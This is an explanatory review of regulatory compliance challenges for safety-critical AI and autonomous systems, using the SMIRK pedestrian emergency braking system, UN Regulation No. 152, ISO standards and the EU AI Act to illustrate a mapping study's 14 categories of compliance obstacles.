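# Regulatory compliance challenges for safety-critical AI and autonomous systems in software engineering research

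## What it means for a safety-critical AI system to comply

Regulatory compliance means that a product and the way it was developed verifiably conform to the rules that apply to them. A carmaker must therefore be able to prove that it followed the rules. For cars, aircraft, drones, robots and medical devices, authorities commonly expect this proof before the product is released, because a fault discovered later can kill people. Many of the rules were written when programmers spelled out a machine's behaviour line by line. Companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) into the same machines, and their engineers report that the older rules fit badly and the newer ones are hard to interpret. Software engineering researchers have been collecting these reports for years. Kosenkov, Elahidoost and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance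 of Software Systems*, reviewed 280 publications and sorted the obstacles into 14 categories.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. An autonomous system makes decisions or acts without a human directing each step. Many systems are only one of the two. Power steering is safety-critical, but the driver directs it, and a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but can hardly hurt anyone. A machine-learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To make one that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect images, mark the people in them, and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of numbers until the output matches the marks. Nobody writes rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so an inspector has no line of code to check against a requirement.

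### Laws, standards and the check before sale

A regulation is a binding public rule from a legislator or an authority. A standard is a technical document from a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and is voluntary unless a law or an authority relies on it. Guidance is advice on how to meet a rule, and a maker may depart from it for good reason. Kosenkov and colleagues count standards as a type of regulation because regulators often rely on them, so their figures cover both. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks whether a product meets the rules before it is sold or used.

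European product law typically sets the required result and lets manufacturers choose how to achieve it. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity with the law. Other technical solutions are also allowed, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* page. Even when following a standard, the manufacturer must still assess the risks and check whether the standard covers all of them, as the German industry association Bitkom points out in *Conformity assessment without hEN* (2025).

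Who checks compliance depends on the country and the product. Under the United Nations vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe and many countries elsewhere, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator tests and orders recalls afterwards. Sometimes an autonomous system cannot meet a rule written for more traditional machines. The maker may then have to find another acceptable means of compliance and get agreement to it, according to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Understanding the requirements of rules and regulations*.

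### A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system small enough to follow from end to end. A group of Swedish research and industry partners built it and published its code and safety evidence. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

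The system helps the driver on rural roads by braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If that time is below four seconds, or about 78 metres at 70 km/h, the software sends the latest camera image to the machine-learned detector, which decides whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a "safety cage" runs two more checks. A second trained model compares the image with the training data, and a set of hand-written rules rejects impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes at full power only if the detection passes both checks.

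The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's covers only single-lane asphalt roads through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The pedestrian must also be upright, not sitting or lying on the road. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish the safety evidence.

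The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, with a high risk of death, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, for instance when the car behind runs into the braking car, whose driver has no chance to counteract it.

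A stricter threshold for braking tends to reduce false alarms but increase misses. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulates a last-resort backup brake for objects crossing the car's path. The brake engaged in 26,276 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided (76%), and engaged needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.1%). Missing a quarter of avoidable collisions would be a poor result for a main brake, but the designers accepted it because they expect the car's main system to handle any crossing that stays in view for longer.

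### From the legal text to the assessor's decision

UN Regulation No. 152, on advanced emergency braking, applies to real cars with this function. The EU's vehicle-safety law lists it in an annex of UN rules that a European Commission draft act would update. The Australian Government's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) contains the regulation's full text.

If a likely collision with a pedestrian is detected at 20 to 60 km/h, the system must demand braking of at least 5 m/s², a little over half of what a good dry road allows. An unladen passenger car must avoid the pedestrian at speeds up to 42 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the pedestrian at up to 35 km/h. Those limits apply on a flat, dry road in good daylight, for one unobstructed pedestrian crossing at a right angle at walking pace. Makers must also design the system to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, because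 the drafters worried that false alarms would lead drivers to switch it off.

Engineers turn such a text into something they can build through requirements engineering, the work of finding, writing, checking and managing what a system must do. They establish which provisions apply, interpret them, and write testable requirements. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) notes that this work is still largely manual and error-prone. SMIRK's developers started from the requirement that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and split it in two. The "if" became a requirement that the detector identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject input unlike the training data.

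The team then set numerical requirements for SMIRK's pedestrian detector. Within 80 metres it must be 93% accurate, and within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. The team took the 93% from a worked example in a guidance document, then checked in the simulator that it was good enough for SMIRK. No law sets any of these figures, so somebody has to choose them, and an assessor will ask why they are not stricter.

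There is a compact way to write what the requirement rests on. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a formula from the requirements literature:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is the requirement (the car does not hit pedestrians), S is the specification of what the machine does, and D is the set of assumptions about the world, for example that the pedestrian is visible. The symbol ⊨ means that R follows when D and S both hold. For a machine-learned component, S is only partly known because the behaviour is learned from data, and much of D is unstated. The same researchers paired a learned pedestrian detector with a hand-written brake controller in a driving simulator, and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in cases with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.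 After each such failure, engineers can change the system, reword the requirement or narrow the assumptions. For instance, they might exclude extreme fog from the operational design domain, but they should not exclude children.

During design, engineers structure the system so that they can later verify compliance. SMIRK's separate safety cage is one such decision. Machine learning data also needs to be designed, and Borg and colleagues wrote requirements for it, such as images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. A matrix links these data requirements to the safety requirements they serve. This matrix provides part of the system's traceability, which means recorded links from each rule to requirements, design, code or data, and tests. Engineers then write the code and train the model during development.

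Testing, or quality assurance, checks the result against the requirements. For verification, the SMIRK team set aside images of figures absent from the model's training data, including the only child in the simulator's catalogue. For a real car, the UN regulation requires tests with a child-sized dummy at 20, about 40 and 60 km/h. Each scenario must succeed twice, with one repeat allowed, and no more than 10% of the pedestrian runs may fail. Simulation can replace some of the track tests, but at least 30% must be physical.

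Passing the tests is not enough. The maker also hands over a documentation package that explains the system's functions, its limits and its safety concept, and opens its hazard analysis, fault analysis and validation results to inspection. Engineers often tie such material together in an assurance case, also called a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Cut down to three lines, one for SMIRK might read:

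- Claim: on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, the detector recognises pedestrians well enough for the braking system to be acceptably safe.
- Argument: it meets every numerical requirement that the engineers derived from the two hazards, on images that played no part in its training.
- Evidence: the hazard analysis, the results on the verification images, and the records of braking tests in the simulator.

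A sceptical reader can challenge any of the lines, but the middle one is usually the weakest because the numbers may not follow from the hazards. The real SMIRK case has 34 items of evidence, though it covers only a road with one pedestrian on it.

The last step in approval is the authority's decision. Before it, a technical service, the test organisation that works for the authority, audits the documents, runs tests, and simulates a fault in at least one unit to see how the system reacts. The authority must grant approval if the vehicle type meets the requirements. The engineers' work continues through deployment and maintenance, because the maker must notify the authority of changes to the approved type, and both the software and the rules keep changing.

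### The main laws and standards

Three ISO documents dominate the literature on road vehicles. All three treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) distinguishes them by the source of the danger. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as built but is not good enough, such as a working camera and detector that miss a child in drizzle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors of the AI system itself. The documents are voluntary, but a regulator can give them force. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, calls for auditors competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

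DO-178C governs aircraft software development, and the American and European aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that the software meets their rules. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an example similar to the pedestrian detector, an aircraft emergency braking system in which a trained model spots "No Entry" signs at an airport. The paper derives the model's performance requirements from a safety objective for the whole system.

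The EU Medical Device Regulation sets the conditions for selling medical devices in Europe, including software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The usual companion standard, IEC 62304, sets out the processes for developing and maintaining medical device software.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under listed EU laws that require a third-party conformity assessment. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and the provider must put each system through a conformity assessment before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, changed parts of the Act, including its dates. The Act affects cars indirectly, by requiring the Commission to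 take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The amendment moved machinery, including many robots, to a similar sector-specific approach. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, a manufacturer should therefore in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

### Safe and compliant are different things

Safety concerns the risk a product poses in use, while compliance concerns whether it conforms to particular rules. Good rules align the two closely, but a product can have either without the other.

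UN Regulation No. 152 requires a car to signal a failure of its emergency braking system with a constant yellow light. A car that used a red light would fail to comply, even if its emergency brake outperformed every rival. Drivers and inspectors benefit from a signal that means the same thing in every car, but its colour has little to do with whether the car stops in time.

A car that detects pedestrians poorly in the dark could win approval under the regulation and still be dangerous on an unlit street, because the pedestrian tests take place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux. In darker conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy, and the technical service may run extra tests, but the table of maximum impact speeds no longer applies. The drafters acknowledge in the introduction that the regulation "cannot cover all the traffic conditions". The American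 counterpart, FMVSS 127, includes pedestrian tests in darkness, so the same car could pass in Europe and fail in the United States. However, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a government freeze have left carmakers unsure whether the rule will take effect by its September 2029 deadline, and in what form.

Borg and colleagues observe that a system can also meet ISO 26262 and remain hazardous, because the standard addresses malfunctions and the hazard may come from weak perception instead. Nouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robotaxi severely injured a pedestrian on a public road while its operator, Cruise, held permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car had detected the pedestrian but misinterpreted the scene after the crash. The department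 then withdrew the permits.

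## How researchers sort the compliance challenges

Kosenkov and colleagues based their 14 categories of compliance challenges entirely on published work. In a mapping study, a literature review that shows what a field has studied, they collected the obstacles that other researchers had written about, grouped similar ones, and counted how many publications mentioned each. The study appeared in *Information and Software Technology* in 2025.

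### From 6,914 search hits to 14 categories

The researchers searched four databases for publications from 2017 to 2023. The title, abstract or keywords had to contain "software", "requirement" and at least one of "regulation", "regulatory", "compliance", "law", "legal" or "certification". They started with 2017 because the EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the first of a new generation of technology laws, in 2016.

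The search returned 6,914 entries, or 5,712 without duplicates. Two researchers divided these, read the titles and abstracts, and checked the full text when they were unsure. To check their consistency, both judged the same 50 publications and agreed on about 96%. They went through 183 borderline cases together, tightened their criteria, and ended with 280 primary studies, meaning the original publications that a review collects.

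The researchers sorted the challenges by open coding, extracting passages first and then deriving categories from them. They accepted any mention of an obstacle, whether a study had investigated it or only remarked on it in the introduction. Of the 280 studies, 255 named at least one. A study can count in several categories, but only once in each, however often it mentions the challenge. The 14 category totals add up to 775, so a study that names any challenge falls into about three categories on average.

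The last two columns of the table give the counts among the 63 studies on safety rules and the 21 on rules for AI and machine learning.

| Category | The challenge | All | Safety | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractness | A rule exists but is too vague or general to be used directly as an engineering requirement | 96 | 15 | 8 |
| Conflict with existing practice | A rule clashes with the way engineers work, or forces them to change it | 84 | 23 | 5 |
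| Demand for domain knowledge | The work takes legal, technical or other expertise that the team lacks | 72 | 5 | 6 |
| Absence of principles and practices | Engineers have no suitable method or tool for achieving compliance | 71 | 14 | 5 |
| Complexity | The rules or the software are too intricate to process without error | 69 | 14 | 8 |
| Interaction between experts | Lawyers, engineers and other specialists must cooperate but differ in terms and outlook | 58 | 3 | 10 |
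| Resource intensity | Compliance takes much money, time or labour | 58 | 12 | 3 |
| Provability | The team must produce evidence and documents that convince an assessor | 55 | 15 | 7 |
| Enforcement | People or systems fail to follow a rule in practice, or follow it only on paper | 52 | 7 | 8 |
| Dynamics of the software context | The rules or the system's surroundings change | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplicity of regulations | Several rules apply at once and may overlap or contradict each other | 35 | 2 | 9 |
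| Dynamics of software systems | The software itself changes, for instance through retraining | 33 | 6 | 7 |
| Organisational challenges | The company leaves responsibility unclear or gives compliance a low priority | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| Regulatory gap | No rule fits the system or one of its properties | 26 | 4 | 12 |

### Safety and AI differ from the rest

Privacy is the largest field in the collection, with 101 studies, so it skews the overall ranking of challenges. Demand for domain knowledge ranks third overall, but 45 of the 72 studies that report it concern privacy, and only 5 of the 63 safety studies report it. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for people who build safety-critical systems such as brakes.

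The figure of 63 understates the literature on safety-critical products. Kosenkov and colleagues classify the main aircraft and car standards, DO-178C and ISO 26262, under safety, but the EU Medical Device Regulation and IEC 62304 under quality, a field with 68 studies. The most common challenge in both fields is conflict with existing practice. For example, one aviation study reports that DO-178C makes it hard to reuse software written without that standard in mind. Abstractness and provability come next in both fields. The researchers had not expected abstractness to rank so high, since safety and quality rules are mostly technical standards, which should be more concrete than laws.

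The regulatory gap comes last in the overall count but first among the AI studies, where 12 of 21 report it. Interaction between experts follows with 10, and multiplicity of regulations with 9. A system can easily face both too many rules and missing ones. A hospital's diagnostic software, for example, can fall under device law, privacy law and a security standard, none of which covers a model that learns.

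The AI studies name between four and five categories each on average, against two for the safety studies, so almost any challenge looks more common in AI when compared by percentage. The order within each column is a better guide. The fields also overlap. Their gap counts add up to about 40, although only 26 studies name a gap, presumably because a study of AI in a medical device, for example, counts under both AI and quality.

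Studies from outside engineering are also disproportionately likely to report missing rules. According to the mapping study's reference lists, at least ten of the 26 studies that report a gap come from medicine, law or risk regulation, even though only 18 of all the listed studies come from outside software engineering and computer science. This may be because lawyers and doctors first ask which rule applies, while engineers usually start work with a standard already chosen.

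The search also stopped in December 2023, before the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the eight studies that deal with the Act or the ethics guidelines that preceded it could discuss only drafts of the Act. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey on the Act's requirements, cites a later interview study with 23 organisations about the Act and its standards, but notes that the interview study did not explicitly cover requirements engineering processes.

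### Where one category ends and the next begins

Kosenkov and colleagues settled doubtful cases by looking at the context of the passage. A practical way to categorize a new complaint is to ask what change would remove the obstacle.

One primary study reports that a safety argument can be so large that regulators cannot grasp it, and that they then struggle to trust the quality of the evidence. Although the argument's size suggests complexity, the researchers classified the study under provability alone. This seems right, because the engineers may understand every part of their system even when the assessor cannot follow the argument. A shorter or better organised argument would help without any change to the system. But if the argument is long because a car has thousands of interacting functions, complexity causes the provability problem, and both labels fit.

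Third-party software is harder to classify because the type of challenge depends on what the rule says. Medical device engineers use the term "software of unknown provenance" for a component whose development they did not control and cannot fully document. According to one primary study, developers' usual design and implementation duties do not apply to such components, which Kosenkov and colleagues count as a regulatory gap. Suppose a team builds its pedestrian detector on a network downloaded from the internet, and nobody knows which images it was trained on. If the rules exempt such components from the usual duties and don't replace them with others, there is a gap that only a rule-maker can close. If the rules require training records that the team cannot produce, the challenge is provability. If the team has to train its own network to meet the standard, the standard conflicts with the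 common practice of reuse, much as in the DO-178C example.

The researchers call a challenge a gap when no applicable rule exists, and abstractness when a rule exists but is not concrete enough. A law that demands "appropriate" accuracy without setting a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss is therefore a case of abstractness, because the law does cover accuracy.

This distinction is hard to apply when legal duties are very general. A law that requires all products to be safe covers every product, so on a strict reading none would face a gap. Kosenkov and colleagues avoid this result by also counting cases where rules exist but apply to something other than software. This makes the category more useful but also more dependent on judgement.

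Paperwork can be a problem of resource intensity or of provability. It is a resource problem when a team knows which documents the assessor wants but lacks the staff to write them, so a larger budget solves it. It becomes a provability problem when nobody knows how many simulated pedestrians would convince the assessor, since the team can spend its whole budget on simulations without producing enough evidence.

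Kosenkov and colleagues seem to have classified one primary study inconsistently. The study reports that engineers lack methods for demonstrating compliance with security standards when they use DevOps, in which teams release and operate software in short, continuous cycles. The word "lack" suggests an absence of practices, "demonstrating" suggests provability, and "DevOps" suggests a conflict with existing practice. The researchers cite the study in their text as an example of provability, but their table lists it under absence of practices and interaction between experts, not under provability.

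One misplaced study hardly matters in a total of 55. But the researchers' agreement score covers which publications to include, so it does not show how often two people would sort the same passage the same way. Because the boundaries between categories are unclear, the difference between 58 studies for resource intensity and 55 for provability is not meaningful, though abstractness, with 96, is too far ahead of regulatory gaps, with 26, for inconsistent sorting to explain the difference.

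### Other ways to sort the same complaints

In *Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development*, Usman, Felderer and colleagues (2021) sorted 19 challenges at the telecommunications firm Ericsson into three groups: six on how the requirements are written, nine on the process and four on resources. They identified the challenges through a workshop and interviews. In the three-hour workshop, six practitioners wrote down what they do for compliance, what they need from others and what makes it difficult. The researchers interviewed a test manager and the person responsible for writing the requirements separately, so that everyone would speak freely.

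All the participants had trouble interpreting the requirements for their own product, and they considered this the hardest part of compliance work. This is a direct judgement of severity, unlike the mapping study's counts, but it comes from eight people in one company whose products are not typical safety-critical systems. A central unit at Ericsson writes the compliance requirements in general terms for more than 100 products, so some of the vagueness comes from the company itself. This may also explain why the 19 challenges include no regulatory gaps, since the participants received requirements that were already written and would be unlikely to notice missing laws.

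In *Towards Automated Continuous Security Compliance*, Angermeir and Moyón (2024) searched earlier publications for 15 challenges that three companies had reported with security in continuous development. They found only four relevant publications, which together described 62 challenges. Six of the 15 company challenges did not appear in them, including how to protect the automated pipeline that builds and releases the software. The researchers merged most of the remaining challenges from the literature into 12 new ones and sorted all 27 into six categories, such as security knowledge and implementation efficiency. Slow production of evidence and the general cost of compliance are listed as separate challenges under efficiency.

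Angermeir and Moyón are right not to dismiss the six unmatched challenges, since further research may still confirm them. With only four publications to search, a literature count can miss problems that are familiar in companies.

Some schemes classify the work that remains for researchers. Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Ul Muram reviewed 41 studies on automatically checking whether a development process follows a standard (*Compliance checking of software processes*, 2022). The challenges they list include choosing a suitable modelling language and increasing automation, which are tasks for people who build checking tools. Kosenkov and colleagues criticise the headings used for these challenges as too abstract and not directly linked to the data behind them.

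*The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) comes closest to an AI counterpart of the mapping study. It reviews 45 articles, selected from 629 search results, and covers healthcare, finance, energy and defence, but not cars or aircraft. It identifies three overlapping challenges: fragmented regulation that lags behind the technology, compliance burdens that smaller companies cannot carry, and governance models too rigid for the way AI develops.

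The three challenges are unevenly supported. Fragmentation and rigid governance each have about 20 entries in the review's table of themes, while the burden on smaller companies has eight. The text gives healthcare diagnostics as an example of that burden, but the table lists only finance and cross-sector studies for it. None of the 45 articles took individuals as its unit of analysis, so the review offers little on the difficulties engineers face day to day.

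*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-day workshop in June 2024 with 30 specialists in autonomous systems, most of them university researchers. The discussion drew on 11 case studies, including a drone that inspects mines and a robot for nuclear plants. The participants grouped the challenges into three engineering areas (verification and validation, engineering for the real world, and software architecture) and added a set that cuts across all three. Certification belongs to this last set, because existing standards are poorly suited to systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments.

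This arrangement treats compliance trouble mostly as a consequence of unsolved technical problems. A team cannot convince the authority because it cannot model the street well enough to know what its tests have missed. The arrangement includes causes that the mapping study's categories leave out. But the report has little about vague or contradictory laws, and it gives no counts because it records expert discussion.

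Reviews that focus more closely on certification often sort the remedies for these challenges. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks for aircraft, summarises a review of certification approaches for safety-critical machine learning. The review found no single method sufficient at all levels of criticality, because mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each meet only some of the certification objectives. The DevSafeOps review by Nouri and colleagues, which covers continuous development of safety-critical systems, uses its own scheme of 11 clusters.

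The same complaint therefore lands in different places, or disappears, depending on who does the sorting. The matches below are approximate.

| Complaint | Ericsson study | Continuous security review | Critical sectors review | Autonomous systems workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is vague | Requirements specification | Absent | Fragmented regulation; burden on smaller companies | Absent |
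| The rule clashes with how engineers work | Specification and process | Security in continuous development | Rigid governance | Certification |
| Compliance costs too much | Resources | Implementation efficiency | Burden on smaller companies | Engineering for the real world |
| The evidence does not convince, or takes too long | Absent | Implementation efficiency | Burden on smaller companies | Verification and validation |
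| No rule fits | Absent | Absent | Fragmented regulation | Certification |

Cost and conflict with existing practice are the only complaints that appear in all four schemes. The complaint that rules are missing appears only in the two schemes that deal with AI or autonomous systems, which is consistent with the mapping study's AI column.

### Why the most frequent challenge may not be the worst

Kosenkov and colleagues scored each of the 280 primary studies 0 or 1 on seven criteria for scientific rigour and industrial relevance. Most studies described their context well, and just over half had a good study design. But 207 (74%) scored 0 on validity, and many of those never discussed why their findings might be wrong. Only 40 (14%) scored 1 on scale, which suggests that most researchers tested their proposals on toy examples.

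A toy example is poor evidence that a method works, but the complaint that motivated the method may still be valid. A bigger problem for the counts is that most studies mention a challenge only as motivation or as a side result, without examining it. Someone who has built a tool for interpreting legal texts has good reason to start the paper by saying that legal texts are vague, and may cite earlier papers that start the same way. The 96 mentions of abstractness could therefore rest on far fewer original observations.

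Researchers also write about problems they can help solve. The mapping study records 624 pairings of a challenge with a proposed remedy, of which 82 involve abstractness and 15 involve regulatory gaps. A software engineer can publish a method for turning a vague rule into requirements but cannot pass a missing law, so fewer papers begin by raising regulatory gaps.

Even a perfect count of mentions would not measure severity, which depends on how long each challenge delayed a product, what it cost, or how often it led an authority to refuse approval. A vague braking requirement might take a team a few weeks to argue over and leave it with a stricter threshold than necessary. A missing approval route for a car that keeps learning could keep the car off the road altogether, but a mention of either challenge adds the same amount to its category's count. Kosenkov and colleagues found very few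 studies that quantify the resources compliance requires.

They found only one primary study that used empirical methods to investigate compliance challenges specifically and systematically. In it, Peixoto and colleagues examined how developers interpret privacy requirements, and their findings fall into seven of the 14 categories. A study of GDPR compliance in small companies covers 12. Neither study concerns safety, but both suggest that the challenges tend to occur together, so any ranking of them is somewhat artificial. Earlier work also had limited empirical support. Usman and colleagues compared their results with five previous studies of compliance challenges, and three of those relied on educated opinion or experience, including the only one about avionics.

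Ruohonen (2025) goes further in *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*. The review covers 21 papers, including the mapping study, and collects their claims that legal requirements are ambiguous, complex and changeable, that engineers lack the knowledge to deal with them, and that companies implement them reluctantly. Ruohonen concludes that none of these claims is backed by robust empirical evidence, and repeats an old criticism of software engineering, "folklore turned into facts". Ruohonen attributes the phrase to a 2019 article co-written by Daniel Mendez, who also co-wrote the mapping study.

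Some of the claims also conflict. Several papers call legal requirements vague, while another describes them as well documented. Some stress that the requirements change, while one holds that they stabilise over time. Ruohonen also argues that such a claim gains no strength when more papers repeat it, which is a direct objection to treating the mapping study's totals as evidence.

The critique has its own limits. Ruohonen started with 602 papers, kept only those with open access, and then selected among them by reading the sentences that contained the words "legal requirement". He excluded papers about one specific law unless they also characterised legal requirements in general. He could therefore have missed good evidence in closed journals or in studies of a single standard, where much safety research is found. The Ericsson study is small, but it shows practitioners struggling to interpret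 requirements, which gives the claim about abstractness at least some direct support. Still, Kosenkov and colleagues broadly agree with the diagnosis, since they too call for more empirical research on the challenges.

Ruohonen proposes surveying practitioners and measuring features of the laws, such as how readable they are and how often they refer to other provisions. The measurements would be easy to make on the rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices. But they would capture complexity better than abstractness, because a short, readable sentence can require a detector to be "sufficiently accurate" and leave engineers to work out what accuracy is sufficient.

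## Rules too abstract to build from

A requirement such as "sufficiently accurate" is too abstract for engineers to build from. Legal requirements are abstract partly because of their purpose. *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering* (2021) explains that legal norms rarely address software directly and pursue more general aims, whereas software requirements capture what users need and what the technology allows.

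### Four forms of abstractness

A vague word has one meaning, but it is unclear exactly which cases it covers. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Engineers know what "representative" means, but they cannot tell from the text whether 200 images of wheelchair users in a dataset of one million are enough.

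An ambiguous word has several meanings, each of which may be precise, so it needs a definition rather than the threshold that would fix a vague word. One aim of German traffic law is the "safety and ease of traffic flow". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that the German word for safety, *Sicherheit*, also means security. An engineer who reads the word as safety will analyse accidents, while one who reads it as security will analyse attacks.

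Some rules set a general goal without a procedure for reaching it or checking that a product has reached it. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act contains no method for measuring how often careful drivers hit pedestrians, or for deciding which roads to include. It leaves these matters to safety principles that a minister must issue.

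A rule can also mix levels of detail. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists specific cybersecurity threats, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* that it has no comparable detail on accuracy or robustness. A team could write a test for poisoned data, but it would have to guess what accuracy is appropriate. It might also assume the list is complete, although Article 9 requires providers to deal with all foreseeable risks.

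Schnitzer and colleagues split Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 separate requirements to find out how much of the text concerns the AI itself. Only 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or people trusting the output too readily. Another 40 require a process, and 20 require a document. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management concern processes, so the provider must set up a system for finding risks but gets no list of risks to look for.

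### Why legislators leave rules abstract

The argument for abstract rules is that legislators cannot predict how technology will change. Nobody can list the sensors and training methods that carmakers will use in ten years, and a law written around today's technology would soon be outdated. But legislators can foresee that pedestrians will still need protection, so they write down that goal and leave engineers to interpret it for each system. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call the abstractness of the AI Act's high-risk requirements deliberate, and Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a legal text cannot usefully specify technical details that keep changing.

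The objection is that people will interpret the same goal differently. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn in *MARLA* (2026) that identical duties can then have different effects in practice. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily judge whether the other's answer is adequate. Researchers have proposed many metrics for accuracy, robustness and bias, but many uses have no agreed threshold. One firm's detector could therefore pass with an error rate that another firm's assessor would reject.

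The classification of the 87 requirements shows this divergence on a small scale. Four raters practised on 21 of the requirements, refining their instructions until they agreed well enough, and then classified all 87 independently. Agreement between pairs of raters on whether a requirement addresses an AI-specific risk ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI, so a carmaker and an outside assessor would probably agree less.

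This is a good argument against letting each firm choose its own threshold, but a weaker one against abstract laws, because concrete rules have drawbacks too. UN Regulation No. 152 can set exact speeds only because its pedestrian tests cover one simple scene. A law with figures for every street, weather condition and type of pedestrian would be very long, and many of the figures would be wrong. It makes more sense for the law to state the goal and for someone to set common figures under it, provided this is done in time.

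### From "unreasonable risk" to a miss rate

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, like the car standards, treats safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This gives engineers a baseline, but still no figure for their detector to meet.

Suppose the team developing the pedestrian detector decides to tolerate 10⁻⁷ missed hazardous events per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours. It also estimates that a car has a critical encounter, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, 10⁻³ times per hour, or once in a thousand hours. The rate of missed events is the rate of encounters multiplied by the share *p* that the detector misses:

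10⁻³ × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The detector may therefore miss at most one critical encounter in 10,000. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any law or standard. The division is simple, but an assessor could dispute the judgement behind each number.

The tolerated rate, 10⁻⁷, is a decision about how much harm is acceptable. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would together miss 30 hazardous events annually, and no engineering method can determine whether 30 is reasonable. The team could derive the rate from human drivers' records, but it would then have to choose between average and careful drivers.

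The encounter rate of 10⁻³ depends on where the car drives and on what counts as a critical encounter. A pedestrian who steps back at the last moment may or may not count. City traffic will produce more encounters than motorway traffic, so a team that averages over both sets too lenient a target for the city.

The result, 10⁻⁴, depends on what counts as a miss. SMIRK's developers allowed their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, 700 times that rate, but their figure applies to single images and an encounter produces many. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in four consecutive images would be 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. They are not independent, because a pedestrian whose dark coat hides them in one image will probably be hard to see in the next.

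The target is also an average, so a detector that never recognised wheelchair users could still meet it if they made up fewer than one in 10,000 critical encounters. The target covers only missed pedestrians, so needless braking requires a separate limit.

The team can also choose whether to account for the driver's ability to intervene. Nolte and colleagues describe risk as a chain: the car behaves hazardously, a pedestrian is nearby, nobody brings the situation under control, and the pedestrian is hurt. The calculation above leaves out the third step. If the team applies the tolerated rate only to events that the driver fails to control, it can allow the detector more misses, as the table shows.

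| Assumption | Encounters the detector may miss |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 10,000 |
| The driver still brakes in time after nine out of ten misses | 1 in 1,000 |
| Critical encounters are ten times as frequent, as they might be in a city | 1 in 100,000 |
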